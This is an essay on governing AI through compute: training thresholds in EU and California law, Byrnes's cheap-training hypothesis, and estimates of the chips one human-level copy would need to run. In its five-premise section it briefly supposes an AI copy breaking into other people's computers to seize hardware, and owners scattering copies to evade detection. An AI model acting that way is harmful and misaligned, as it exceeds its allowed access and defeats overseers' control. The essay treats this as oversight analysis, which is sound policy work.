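# Controlling AI through the computing power needed to run it, when training is cheap

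## Why attention might move from training AI to running it

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the computing hardware it depends on. Chips are expensive physical objects, and tens of thousands of them in one building are hard to hide, whereas software and ideas spread easily. The AI laws of the European Union and California apply this approach to training. Under these laws, developers take on legal duties if they train a model with more than a set amount of computation.

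Controlling AI through the computing power used to train it depends on leading AIs needing an enormous amount of computing to train. A few researchers think this need is temporary. If somebody learned to train a human-level AI on hardware that hobbyists own, legal thresholds for training compute would fail to cover the people regulators most needed to reach, and governments would have to look for another physical bottleneck. The obvious candidate is the hardware needed to run the AI, especially many copies of it. No such AI exists, so the evidence on whether controlling that hardware would work is mostly indirect.

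### Training, running and copying

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a certain structure. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters so that the model learns from it (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Running the model, or inference, uses the parameters, without changing them, to compute an output from an input. A developer trains a model once, perhaps with later revisions, but inference happens every time someone uses it.

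The computation used for training and running AI is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A total amount of work is given in FLOP and a speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Confusing the two invalidates most arguments in this area. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week of continuous work. Training compute is a total, summed over all the chips and time used to train a model. Speed is the more natural measure for a running AI, because the AI occupies a certain number of FLOP/s of hardware for as long as it works.

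A model's parameters are numbers in a file, so copying them costs almost nothing. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The copy doesn't have to be trained again, unlike a second surgeon, who takes as many years to educate as the first.

A file on a drive does no work, however, until a chip holds the parameters in memory and computes with them, and running more instances at once takes more chip capacity. Here, "copy" means a running instance, not a duplicate of the file, and a "human-level copy" is one that does intellectual work about as well and as fast as a very able person. The owner of a trained AI therefore pays for training only once but has a continuing need for hardware that grows with the number of copies.

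### Why the law counts training

Regulators chose to base their rules on the compute used once, to train a model. Heim and Koessler, who defend this choice, give several reasons for it. For a given type of model and training method, more compute has reliably lowered the model's prediction error (a pattern known as a scaling law), and lower error has tended to bring greater ability. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and a company that rents out the chips can help to verify the amount without learning the developer's secrets. Anyone who uses less compute to avoid the rule will normally end up with a weaker model, which concerns the regulator less. And because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves small firms unregulated.

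The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against intruders and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

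California's SB 53 uses the same number. Its definition, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, covers any "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that deploys such a model must publish a transparency report on it, according to a summary in the National Law Review, and the most demanding duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

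The Nvidia H100, a common reference point for AI chips, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed, one H100 would need some 3,000 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would need nearly four months, and longer in practice, because chips never reach full speed in a training run. Anyone who crosses the threshold is therefore running an operation the size of a data centre, with suppliers, power contracts and staff.

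Neither law does much to control what happens to the hardware afterwards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act impose obligations only on model developers. An earlier Californian bill that failed, SB 1047, would also have bound the companies that supply the computing power. One provision of the American executive order did cover hardware. Heim and Koessler mention in a footnote that it required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity *per second*, and this applied whether the owner used the cluster to train an AI or to run one.

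### A weakening measure

Heim and Koessler presented training compute only as a first filter, an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely. It has become less accurate even for that purpose, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, described in a 2025 essay written with policy writers from Google DeepMind. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, and a bigger first phase meant a better model. Developers have since found other ways to use compute to improve models.

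Reasoning training teaches a language model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built from the same base model. The score on a set of very hard science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the extra training probably used less than a tenth of the original training compute. Part of the gain came from letting the model think longer while in use, which is inference. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. A rule that counts only the student's training leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Tools such as web search and coding environments add more ability after training, without using any more training compute.

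In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high. Read literally, SB 53's definition of a "frontier model" excludes any model below that threshold, however capable it is. The law still covers Anthropic as long as the company has trained or begun to train even one model above the threshold, but the duty to publish a report at release applies to individual frontier models. The European threshold is ten times lower and may well cover the same models, but Kaplan did not say how far below 10^26 FLOP they fell.

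In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN (2026) read the figure as bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute, and relayed a clarification that it includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov was less alarmed in his reply. He guessed that Anthropic's largest models had passed the threshold, perhaps reaching 3 × 10^26, and thought a rival would still need about 10^26 to match them, even with a recent threefold gain in efficiency. If he is right, the threshold is roughly correct for the most capable models but is now too high to catch the tier just below.

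Legislators can partly cope with erosion on that scale. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Epoch AI doubts that lowering the threshold will be enough when the training process itself keeps changing. But it expects the most capable models to keep coming from the biggest spenders, which is a reason to keep some compute threshold. There are also signs of interest in overseeing AI after training. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, the Governor of California (2026) proposed independent testing during both training and deployment, and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are recommendations, and they concern companies the state already knows about.

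### The cheap-training hypothesis

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a far more drastic forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks that large language models, the text-trained systems behind Claude and ChatGPT, will never become general intelligences in his sense, which requires that an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He expects a different learning method, one that resembles the brain's, to get there with very little hardware. He guesses that an AI matching a human in ability and speed would need "something like one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics card in a good home computer, both to train from scratch and to run. Once the method is known, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train such an AI.

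No adjustment to the current thresholds would deal with that. A gaming card that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of an H100's speed, performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year of uninterrupted work. That is about 3,000 times less than the European threshold and 30,000 times less than the Californian one. If the AI learned as slowly as people do and needed thirty years of experience at that rate (its owner could try to shorten the wait with more cards), the total would be about 10^23 FLOP, still a hundredth of the European threshold. A threshold low enough to cover this would also cover a vast amount of ordinary computing. SB 53's revenue test would also miss a person training an AI alone.

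Byrnes's main reason for thinking that a compact learning method can reach human level is that the human brain already uses one, though nobody has yet worked out what it is. He regards the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning system. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, which start out random and learn nearly everything. Even if that description is wrong, he argues, the design of the whole brain still fits into a rather small genome and changed little after our line split from the chimpanzees'. People with that same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, which evolution had not prepared them for. He adds that performance can depend on compute differently for different methods, as it already does for older and newer types of language model, so the curves that engineers know from today's models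 may not apply to the next kind.

The brain shows that such learning is possible, but not that anyone will discover the method soon. Byrnes notes that decades of work and billions of dollars have failed to produce it, and he mentions a timeline of "probably 5–25 years" without relying on it. The brain's existence also doesn't establish the gaming card estimate, which depends on how much computing a brain really performs and how well a chip could imitate it. Byrnes calls that estimate a guess based on his own opinions about what the brain computes. He also acknowledges that few people agree with him, estimating that probably more than 95 percent of those who work on AI safety and governance see language models as being on a continuous path to superintelligence.

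Kaplan's figure does not confirm Byrnes's prediction, because the efficiency gains at Anthropic are improvements to language models that still require very large installations, and such gains may not carry over to small machines. Many improvements to algorithms help little or even do harm at small scale and help more as training compute grows, a pattern that Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates with invented numbers. The one real measurement near the scale of a home computer comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP, about a day's work for the gaming card above. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made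 it 3.7 times more efficient, a combined factor of about 44 in six years. The test used easy questions and only public methods, so it may understate what the leading companies know. Even so, 44 is far below 30,000, so training on one card would require a break with the trend, as Byrnes predicts.

Byrnes's critics mainly reply that language models may reach human-level AI first. Evidence of their progress has strengthened since he wrote. OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed body of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Predicting code better still falls short of founding a company unaided, so this does not refute Byrnes, who said the question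 would probably be resolved quite soon. But the faster progress makes it more likely that the first human-level AI will be trained in a large data centre, where rules on training can apply.

Even then, training could later become cheap, because very capable language models might themselves discover the brain-like method. Byrnes considers this objection but doubts they would, and says he isn't sure he would care, since he is worried about the world after the discovery. The order of events does matter for a regulator, because a government that already had powerful AI and some experience of governing it would be better prepared for AI that is cheap to train.

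### The argument in five premises

Suppose Byrnes is right about training, or a government thinks the chance is high enough to plan for. The case for monitoring the running of AI then depends on five premises.

1. **Training is cheap.** A human-level brain-like AI can learn on hardware that tens of thousands of people could afford. If this is false, training thresholds keep their value, perhaps at lower numbers, and control over running is a useful supplement with no great weight on it. There is a middle case in which training takes several hundred data-centre chips, too many for a hobbyist and far too few for today's lines to notice. A lower line might deal with that.

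2. **Each copy still needs substantial hardware.** Otherwise a person with a few gaming cards could run a staff of AI workers at home. Byrnes, as it happens, rejects this premise: he expects enough chips to be lying around already for hundreds of millions of copies. The hardware per copy also shrinks as chips and methods improve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

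3. **Serious danger needs many copies.** Perhaps one able mind, or ten, adds little to what a determined group could get by hiring experts, and catastrophe takes the labour of thousands. But if a single copy can do grave harm, or can break into other people's computers and take the hardware it lacks, a limit on numbers arrives too late. Governments would then have to prevent the training itself or harden whatever the AI might attack.

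4. **Hardware for many copies can be detected.** Large installations draw power, give off heat and leave records of purchase. An owner could instead scatter the copies over hundreds of houses, or rent capacity in small lots under many names. Should that work, a ceiling on running would bind only people who were willing to obey it.

5. **What is detected can be controlled.** An inspector who finds a hall full of chips has to tell a dangerous AI from a film studio or a weather model, has to have the legal power to act, and has to act before the file has gone somewhere else. A site in a country that refuses to cooperate may be visible from orbit and still out of reach. Without control, detection yields a warning, which is worth something, but the AI goes on running.

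The premises about hardware per copy, dangerous numbers and detection have to be judged together. Let *h* be the hardware that one copy needs, *n* the number of copies at which the danger becomes serious, and *d* the smallest amount of hardware, in one place or scattered, that an authority could reliably find. Watching for running AIs can give warning in time only if *n* × *h* is greater than *d*. It can therefore still work when *h* is small, provided *n* is very large. If each copy needs one gaming card, a million copies need a million cards, which would be hard to hide, but twenty copies need only twenty cards, which would fit in a spare bedroom.

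## How much computing one human-level copy would need

Nobody has measured *h*, the hardware that one copy needs, because nobody has built a brain-like AI. Researchers have instead estimated how much computing the human brain does and what hardware would match it. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) surveys the neuroscience and gives a very wide range. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) starts from the same figures and concludes that one gaming card is probably enough. Other estimates run to hundreds or thousands of chips, sometimes because the limit is memory rather than speed.

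### What the copy has to do

In these estimates, a human-level copy is one that can do any desk work a leading scientist or engineer can, including learning an unfamiliar subject, at the same speed and around the clock. Relaxing any of these conditions changes how much hardware is needed, though sometimes by less than one might expect.

An AI that runs around the clock can think much more slowly than a human and still do nearly a full-time job. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a copy that runs nonstop at human speed does the work of more than four employees. A copy running at a fifth of that speed needs only a fifth of the FLOP/s and still does about 1,750 human hours of work a year. Its owner loses little unless the work is urgent. Slowing a copy down doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because everything the AI knows still has to be stored where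 the chips can reach it.

If the estimate starts from the brain, requiring a higher level of skill adds little to the computing power needed. Byrnes sets his bar at John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician who contributed to quantum theory, economics and computer design, because he cares about an AI that can invent new science and technology. But von Neumann did his work with an ordinary human brain, and Carlsmith treats all human brains as roughly alike at his level of precision, since their size varies by no more than about a factor of two.

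Narrowing the range of tasks could matter far more. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as saying that playing chess much better than any human takes a computation far smaller than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked this roughly by comparing a superhuman chess network, which has fewer than 50 million parameters, with a honeybee, which has perhaps a billion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Christiano also thought it conceivable that a mind as clever as a crow would beat humans at science if it were designed for that. Nobody has shown this, but the possibility means that a regulator worried about an AI with one dangerous speciality can't treat a whole-brain figure as a safe minimum.

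### Carlsmith's arithmetic

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software, not how few would be needed. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer.

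The method he trusts most, which he calls mechanistic, estimates the computing power needed to reproduce the signals between brain cells. A nerve cell, or neuron, fires by sending an electrical pulse, called a spike, down a fibre to its synapses with other neurons. The calculation multiplies three quantities.

1. **Synapses.** The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
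2. **Firing rate.** A synapse receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several older estimates assumed averages of that order. The brain could not afford it. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.
3. **FLOP per spike.** One FLOP is enough if a spike does no more than add a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100, because the effect of a real spike rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, which one engineer budgets at 40 FLOP, and because synapses may do other things that nobody has understood yet.

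The first two quantities give 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. Multiplying by 1 to 100 FLOP per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

A model of the brain also has to calculate when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a computer may have to repeat this calculation every few milliseconds or more often, whereas a synapse needs computing only when a spike arrives. A very simple rule, applied every 10 milliseconds, needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of the electrical currents in a neuron, need about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 for the brain. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and most of the models of learning that experts suggested to Carlsmith fit within another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slowly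 diffusing chemicals and the activity of supporting cells called glia, to add little, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. Since he rounds to the nearest power of ten or so, the total stays at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Both ends of the range could be wrong. A simulation that had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not there was a spike, would need at least 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also discusses a 2020 study in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the behaviour of one detailed simulated cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's calculation, about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for that single cell, which comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He gives this result limited weight, partly because Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough. Predicting a system can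 also take more computing than replacing the work it does. For example, it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work.

Estimates could also be too high by just as much. Suppose somebody applied the mechanistic method to a computer chip without knowing how it worked. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors that can switch about 10^9 times per second. At one FLOP per switch, the estimate would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting spikes may involve a similar mistake, since the brain seems to use many unreliable neurons to represent what one reliable number could.

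Carlsmith tried three other methods but relied on them less. The functional method takes the computing power a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Comparing image-recognition software with the visual cortex suggests 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work. Estimates from the retina run from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. The brain's 20 watts would allow at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second, and most of the experts Carlsmith discussed this with thought matching the brain would take fewer FLOP/s than that. He only sketched the third method, which is based on how fast information moves around the brain.

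Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is under 10 percent. One H100 supplies 10^15 FLOP/s but might still fall short, because he assumed that the computer had all the memory it needed and could move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. He warned readers against using his figures to decide which actual machines could match a person.

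### From 10^15 to one gaming card

Byrnes goes through the same multiplication and usually picks the low end. He prefers 10^14 synapses because he traces the figure of 10^15 to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that assumed every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. He is comfortable with one FLOP per spike because, on one account he finds plausible, a cortical neuron processes its inputs through simple logical steps, "just some ANDs and ORs". These choices give a total of at most 10^14 FLOP/s. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card when he wrote in January 2023, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

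He then argues that even 10^14 is generous, because that is the computing needed to imitate neurons, and a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write that method directly for a chip. He would divide the figure by perhaps 100 for this, though he says he does so "without justification". In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The 1990 Super Nintendo console ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wrote an emulator to reproduce it perfectly struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Less faithful emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, with patches for particular titles. Another program simulated every transistor of very old games, and in 2011 the fastest computer available still couldn't run the 1972 game *Pong* on it at full speed.

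The example is good evidence that the level of detail can greatly change how much computing an emulation needs, since the perfect emulator needed 120 times the clock speed of the rough ones. It is weaker evidence that a brain-like AI would get a similar reduction, because the people who wrote the rough emulators knew what the console was supposed to do, and their programs still needed a computer eight times faster than the original. It is also unclear what a spike corresponds to. A rewrite could remove most of the computation if a spike is like the switching of one transistor, but there may be little to remove if it is more like a multiplication in an artificial neural network, where nearly every operation contributes to the answer. Byrnes's main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because his upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s doesn't assume any reduction.

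He put a probability of 75 percent on one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 being enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. He gave 85 percent to a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 being able to run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both estimates assume that engineers have had about three years to make the method efficient after it becomes widely known. He reviewed the estimates in June 2024 and kept them. They are one researcher's judgments, and he lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computing, make up for it with brute force, and still haven't found it years later.

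Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, has gone much lower, saying he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got general intelligence onto a 1995 home computer. Byrnes doesn't pursue this. He thinks a smaller requirement changes nothing, because AI that fits on one gaming card is already beyond control. But the requirement does matter for an argument about the number of copies. If Byrnes's factor of 100 is right, one card could do the arithmetic for about a hundred copies. With enough memory, the twenty copies that might otherwise fill a spare bedroom with cards could share one card.

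In January 2023, the median estimate of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's figure, or the arithmetic of 300 H100s. Byrnes found only one participant who gave a specific reason for such a high number, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who expected evolution to have brought neurons within a few powers of ten of the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. The limit is a poor guide here because a spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times that energy, and much of it goes into carrying the signal along a fibre, which involves no computing.

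Byrnes suspects that the forecasters were imagining a huge language model. The Metaculus question set a lower bar than his, and he finds it plausible that present methods could pass it at a large enough scale. This would explain why the forecasters gave a higher estimate of the computing needed, even though their test was easier. If he is right, their median is a forecast for a different kind of machine and is little help in estimating what a brain-like one would need.

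### How much it has to remember

A fast enough chip is no use on its own if it can't hold the AI's knowledge, and estimates of the memory needed differ by more than estimates of the speed. Byrnes first put the useful information in an adult brain at 10 gigabytes or less. He started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which he guessed would compress to about 100 gigabytes. He thought it held 100 times as much of the relevant knowledge (vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insect species) as any person, so a person would hold about one gigabyte of it. He guessed that this sort of knowledge takes up at least a tenth of the cortex, which would put the whole cortex at 10 gigabytes at most. As a check, he calculated that storing 100 bits every second for 25 years also adds up to about 10 gigabytes, and he thought this rate was, if anything, too high.

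One reader objected in the comments that this reasoning is circular. GPT-3 did not have human-level ability, and nobody knows how much capacity such ability takes.

In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. First, he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after another reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly learned some 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone would fill about 3 gigabytes even when compressed, and possibly a good deal more. Second, he had confused the information a brain has stored with the capacity it needs to learn. A learning system may have to keep track of a vast number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Someone can delete most of this afterwards and keep a compact model, but the system needs the space while it is learning.

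Jacob Cannell, who has written about brain-like AI and its hardware, gives that capacity much more weight. Byrnes reports that Cannell thinks training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics chips instead of one, because of the memory required rather than the arithmetic. Byrnes also summarises Cannell's criticism of a draft, warning that he may have misunderstood it. In that summary, squeezing the brain's knowledge into a small file would increase the FLOP needed to use it.

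Byrnes tested this against GPT-3. He estimated that the model uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process one piece of text and learn from it. If a whole brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it would use 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take. The brain therefore seems to use ten times as much computing as GPT-3, although it should use less if its large storage existed to save computing. A commenter redid the calculation with about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for GPT-3 and a lower possible figure for the brain, and found no clear difference between the two. The commenter also pointed out that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the text, which the extra capacity might make possible. The comparison is weak evidence because it equates a thought with one step of a model that was far from human level.

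An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for Byrnes's first estimate of 10 gigabytes, but 100 gigabytes would need five cards. Byrnes didn't lower his odds after the correction, saying that he had left himself enough margin. His position is partly defensible, because 100 gigabytes is his upper limit and a PC also has ordinary memory outside the graphics card. He argues that people don't use most of what they know at any given moment, which is why a friend sometimes has to jog their memory. An AI that worked the same way could keep unused knowledge in the slower memory and fetch it when needed. Whether it could do so quickly enough depends on memory bandwidth and the type of chip.

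If an AI instead needs one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, that comes to 100 terabytes of memory. This would fill about 4,200 gaming cards, or 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which is close to Cannell's thousand. The cards would supply far more arithmetic than Byrnes or Carlsmith thinks necessary, and most of it would go unused.

Cannell's number is for training. It would not apply to running today's language models once they are trained, but it may apply to running a brain-like AI, which would probably go on learning while it works. Byrnes himself considers this kind of continual learning "absolutely critical" for real general intelligence. A copy that keeps learning has to keep at least some of the memory it learned with. Byrnes expects that the AI would consult its mass of unlikely hypotheses less than 1 percent of the time and could otherwise work from a much smaller store. If he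 is wrong, running a copy would take as much memory as training it, and a copy shrunk to fit on one card would no longer learn new trades.

### Would the first copies be much larger?

All the small estimates describe a mature technology. One objection is that the first human-level AI will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest computers, and that efficient versions will arrive only later, when powerful AI is already available to help the world cope with them. This is consistent with Carlsmith's work, because he asked how much computing would be enough with the right software, not how hard that software might be to find. Some people also expect software to remain less efficient than the brain for a long time, because programmers would have to rediscover the many finely tuned mechanisms that evolution built into it.

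Byrnes doubts that the machinery is so elaborate and thinks a small team could get the important parts right by trial and error. He also questions whether the first version would be big. Far more people experiment on small computers than on giant ones, so a university group or start-up might well be the first to find a new learning method. It would then try to reach human level with the machines it had, which is easier than rewriting the method for a huge cluster and persuading somebody to pay for it. This is plausible if the method works well at small scale, but less so if its advantages appear only with a lot of computing, as has happened with many improvements to language models.

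Even if the first copies are enormous, their size protects the public only until somebody makes them smaller. Nobody can measure how long that would take for brain-like AI. The nearest parallel is the time between the release of a leading closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability, which anyone can download.

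According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, measured on an index that combines many tests. An earlier Epoch AI comparison put the delay at three months. The delay is longer for some skills. In *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, it was six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute put the delay in cyber at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, open models were eight to ten months behind on tests with unpublished questions and four to six months behind on public ones. We would expect this difference if some models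 had seen the public questions in training, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

These delays are short, but a model that anyone can download may still be too large to run at home. The investor Tunguz's (2026) July list of open-weight releases includes Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, or about 58 gaming cards. One card holds at most 48 billion parameters at that compression, so somebody with one card has to wait until a model nearly sixty times smaller can do the same work. This takes longer than the four to ten months before the large open version appears. For a government, the months in these comparisons are the time until any company or university department with a server room could run the AI, and home users would be able to run it later.

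The parallel could mislead in either direction. The companies behind the leading open-weight models have large computing clusters, and they can train on the answers of the models they are trying to match. Owners of a brain-like AI might keep it secret, which would slow imitators down. But if training is as cheap as Byrnes expects, imitators would need little more than the idea, and they wouldn't have to wait for a company to publish a model. If a brain-like AI needs a byte for every synapse, better programming might reduce the arithmetic without reducing the 100 terabytes of memory, so each copy would still need large hardware until memory became cheaper.

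### Three cases

The low case uses Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s and his original memory figure of 10 gigabytes. The middle case uses 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough, and Byrnes's corrected memory limit of 100 gigabytes. The high case uses 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and one byte of memory per synapse. That much memory takes 4,200 cards, which is also enough for the Metaculus median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, since that speed would take about 3,000.

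The evidence on processing speed favours the low and middle cases, though the neuroscience is too unsettled to rule out the high one. There is much less evidence on memory, and the high case depends almost entirely on how much memory a copy needs. If 100 gigabytes were enough, even a copy that needed 10^17 FLOP/s would fit on 1,000 cards. Running a copy at a fifth of human speed would cut the middle case from ten cards to five, where memory becomes the limit, and would leave the high case unchanged.

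The table uses 10^14 FLOP/s and 24 gigabytes of memory for an RTX 4090, and 10^15 FLOP/s and 80 gigabytes for an H100. The number of chips for one copy is the larger of the numbers needed for speed and for memory. Real installations would be larger, because chips never reach their full speed in practice and connecting thousands of them reduces performance further.

| Case | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Gaming cards for speed | Gaming cards for memory | Gaming cards per copy | H100s per copy |
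|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^14 | 10 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, mostly idle |
| Middle | 10^15 | 100 GB | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| High | 10^17 | 100 TB | 1,000 | 4,200 | 4,200 | 1,250 |

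## Whether brain-like learning would run well on ordinary graphics chips

The estimates of one or ten gaming cards per copy assume that a chip works at its full rated speed. Graphics chips come close to that speed only when they multiply large, full tables of numbers, which is most of what today's language models do. In the brain, by contrast, a neuron sends signals to a few thousand others scattered among billions, and most neurons are silent at any moment. If a brain-like AI kept that pattern, a gaming card might deliver only a small fraction of its rated speed, and each copy would need much more hardware than estimated.

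### Arithmetic is faster than memory

A graphics chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. The RTX 4090 can move about 10^12 bytes per second between its memory and its arithmetic units, a rate called its memory bandwidth. To reach its rated 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, it must perform about 80 operations for every byte it fetches. For data-centre chips doing low-precision arithmetic, the figure is closer to 1,000.

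Multiplying two full tables easily meets this condition. If each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the chip uses each number 1,000 times. Multiplying a table by a single column uses each number in the table only once, for two operations. At one byte per number, the card would then run at about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 2 percent of its rated speed.

Sparse connections are a further problem for graphics chips. A widely used model of the cortex under one square millimetre of brain surface has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. A full table of its possible connections would have 6 billion entries, 95 percent of them zero. In a whole brain, only about one in a hundred million possible connections exists. A programmer can either waste arithmetic on the zeros or store only the real connections, which the processor must then fetch from scattered places in memory. With the second method, processors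 spend most of their time waiting for data, according to *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026).

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell, who expects training to take about 1,000 chips, estimates that the whole brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second and stores 10 terabytes. Because the brain's connections are sparse, he thinks a chip that processes full matrices, including the zeros, might need 10^16 FLOP/s to match it. He compares this with a high-end chip that has 10^15 FLOP/s, 100 gigabytes of memory and 10^12 memory operations per second. On these figures, ten chips would have enough arithmetic, but it would take 100 either to hold the data or to fetch it fast enough.

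Byrnes replies that a brain-like AI would need to read far less data from memory. If everything it knows fits into 10 gigabytes, an RTX 4090 can read all of it 100 times per second. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he admits that he has no tight argument that this is enough for human-speed thinking, but he considers it very likely.

His later limit of 100 gigabytes weakens this reply. One card has the bandwidth to read that much only ten times per second, or three times in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. But one card can't hold 100 gigabytes. Five cards could each read their own share at the same time and so read it all 50 times per second, and the ten cards of the middle case would manage 100.

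Someone with only one card could keep most of the knowledge in the PC's ordinary memory. The connection to the card carries roughly 30 gigabytes per second, so fetching all 76 gigabytes that don't fit on the card would take about two and a half seconds, while fetching one gigabyte on a relevant subject would take a thirtieth of a second. That is fast enough for occasional recall, provided the AI can identify which gigabyte it needs.

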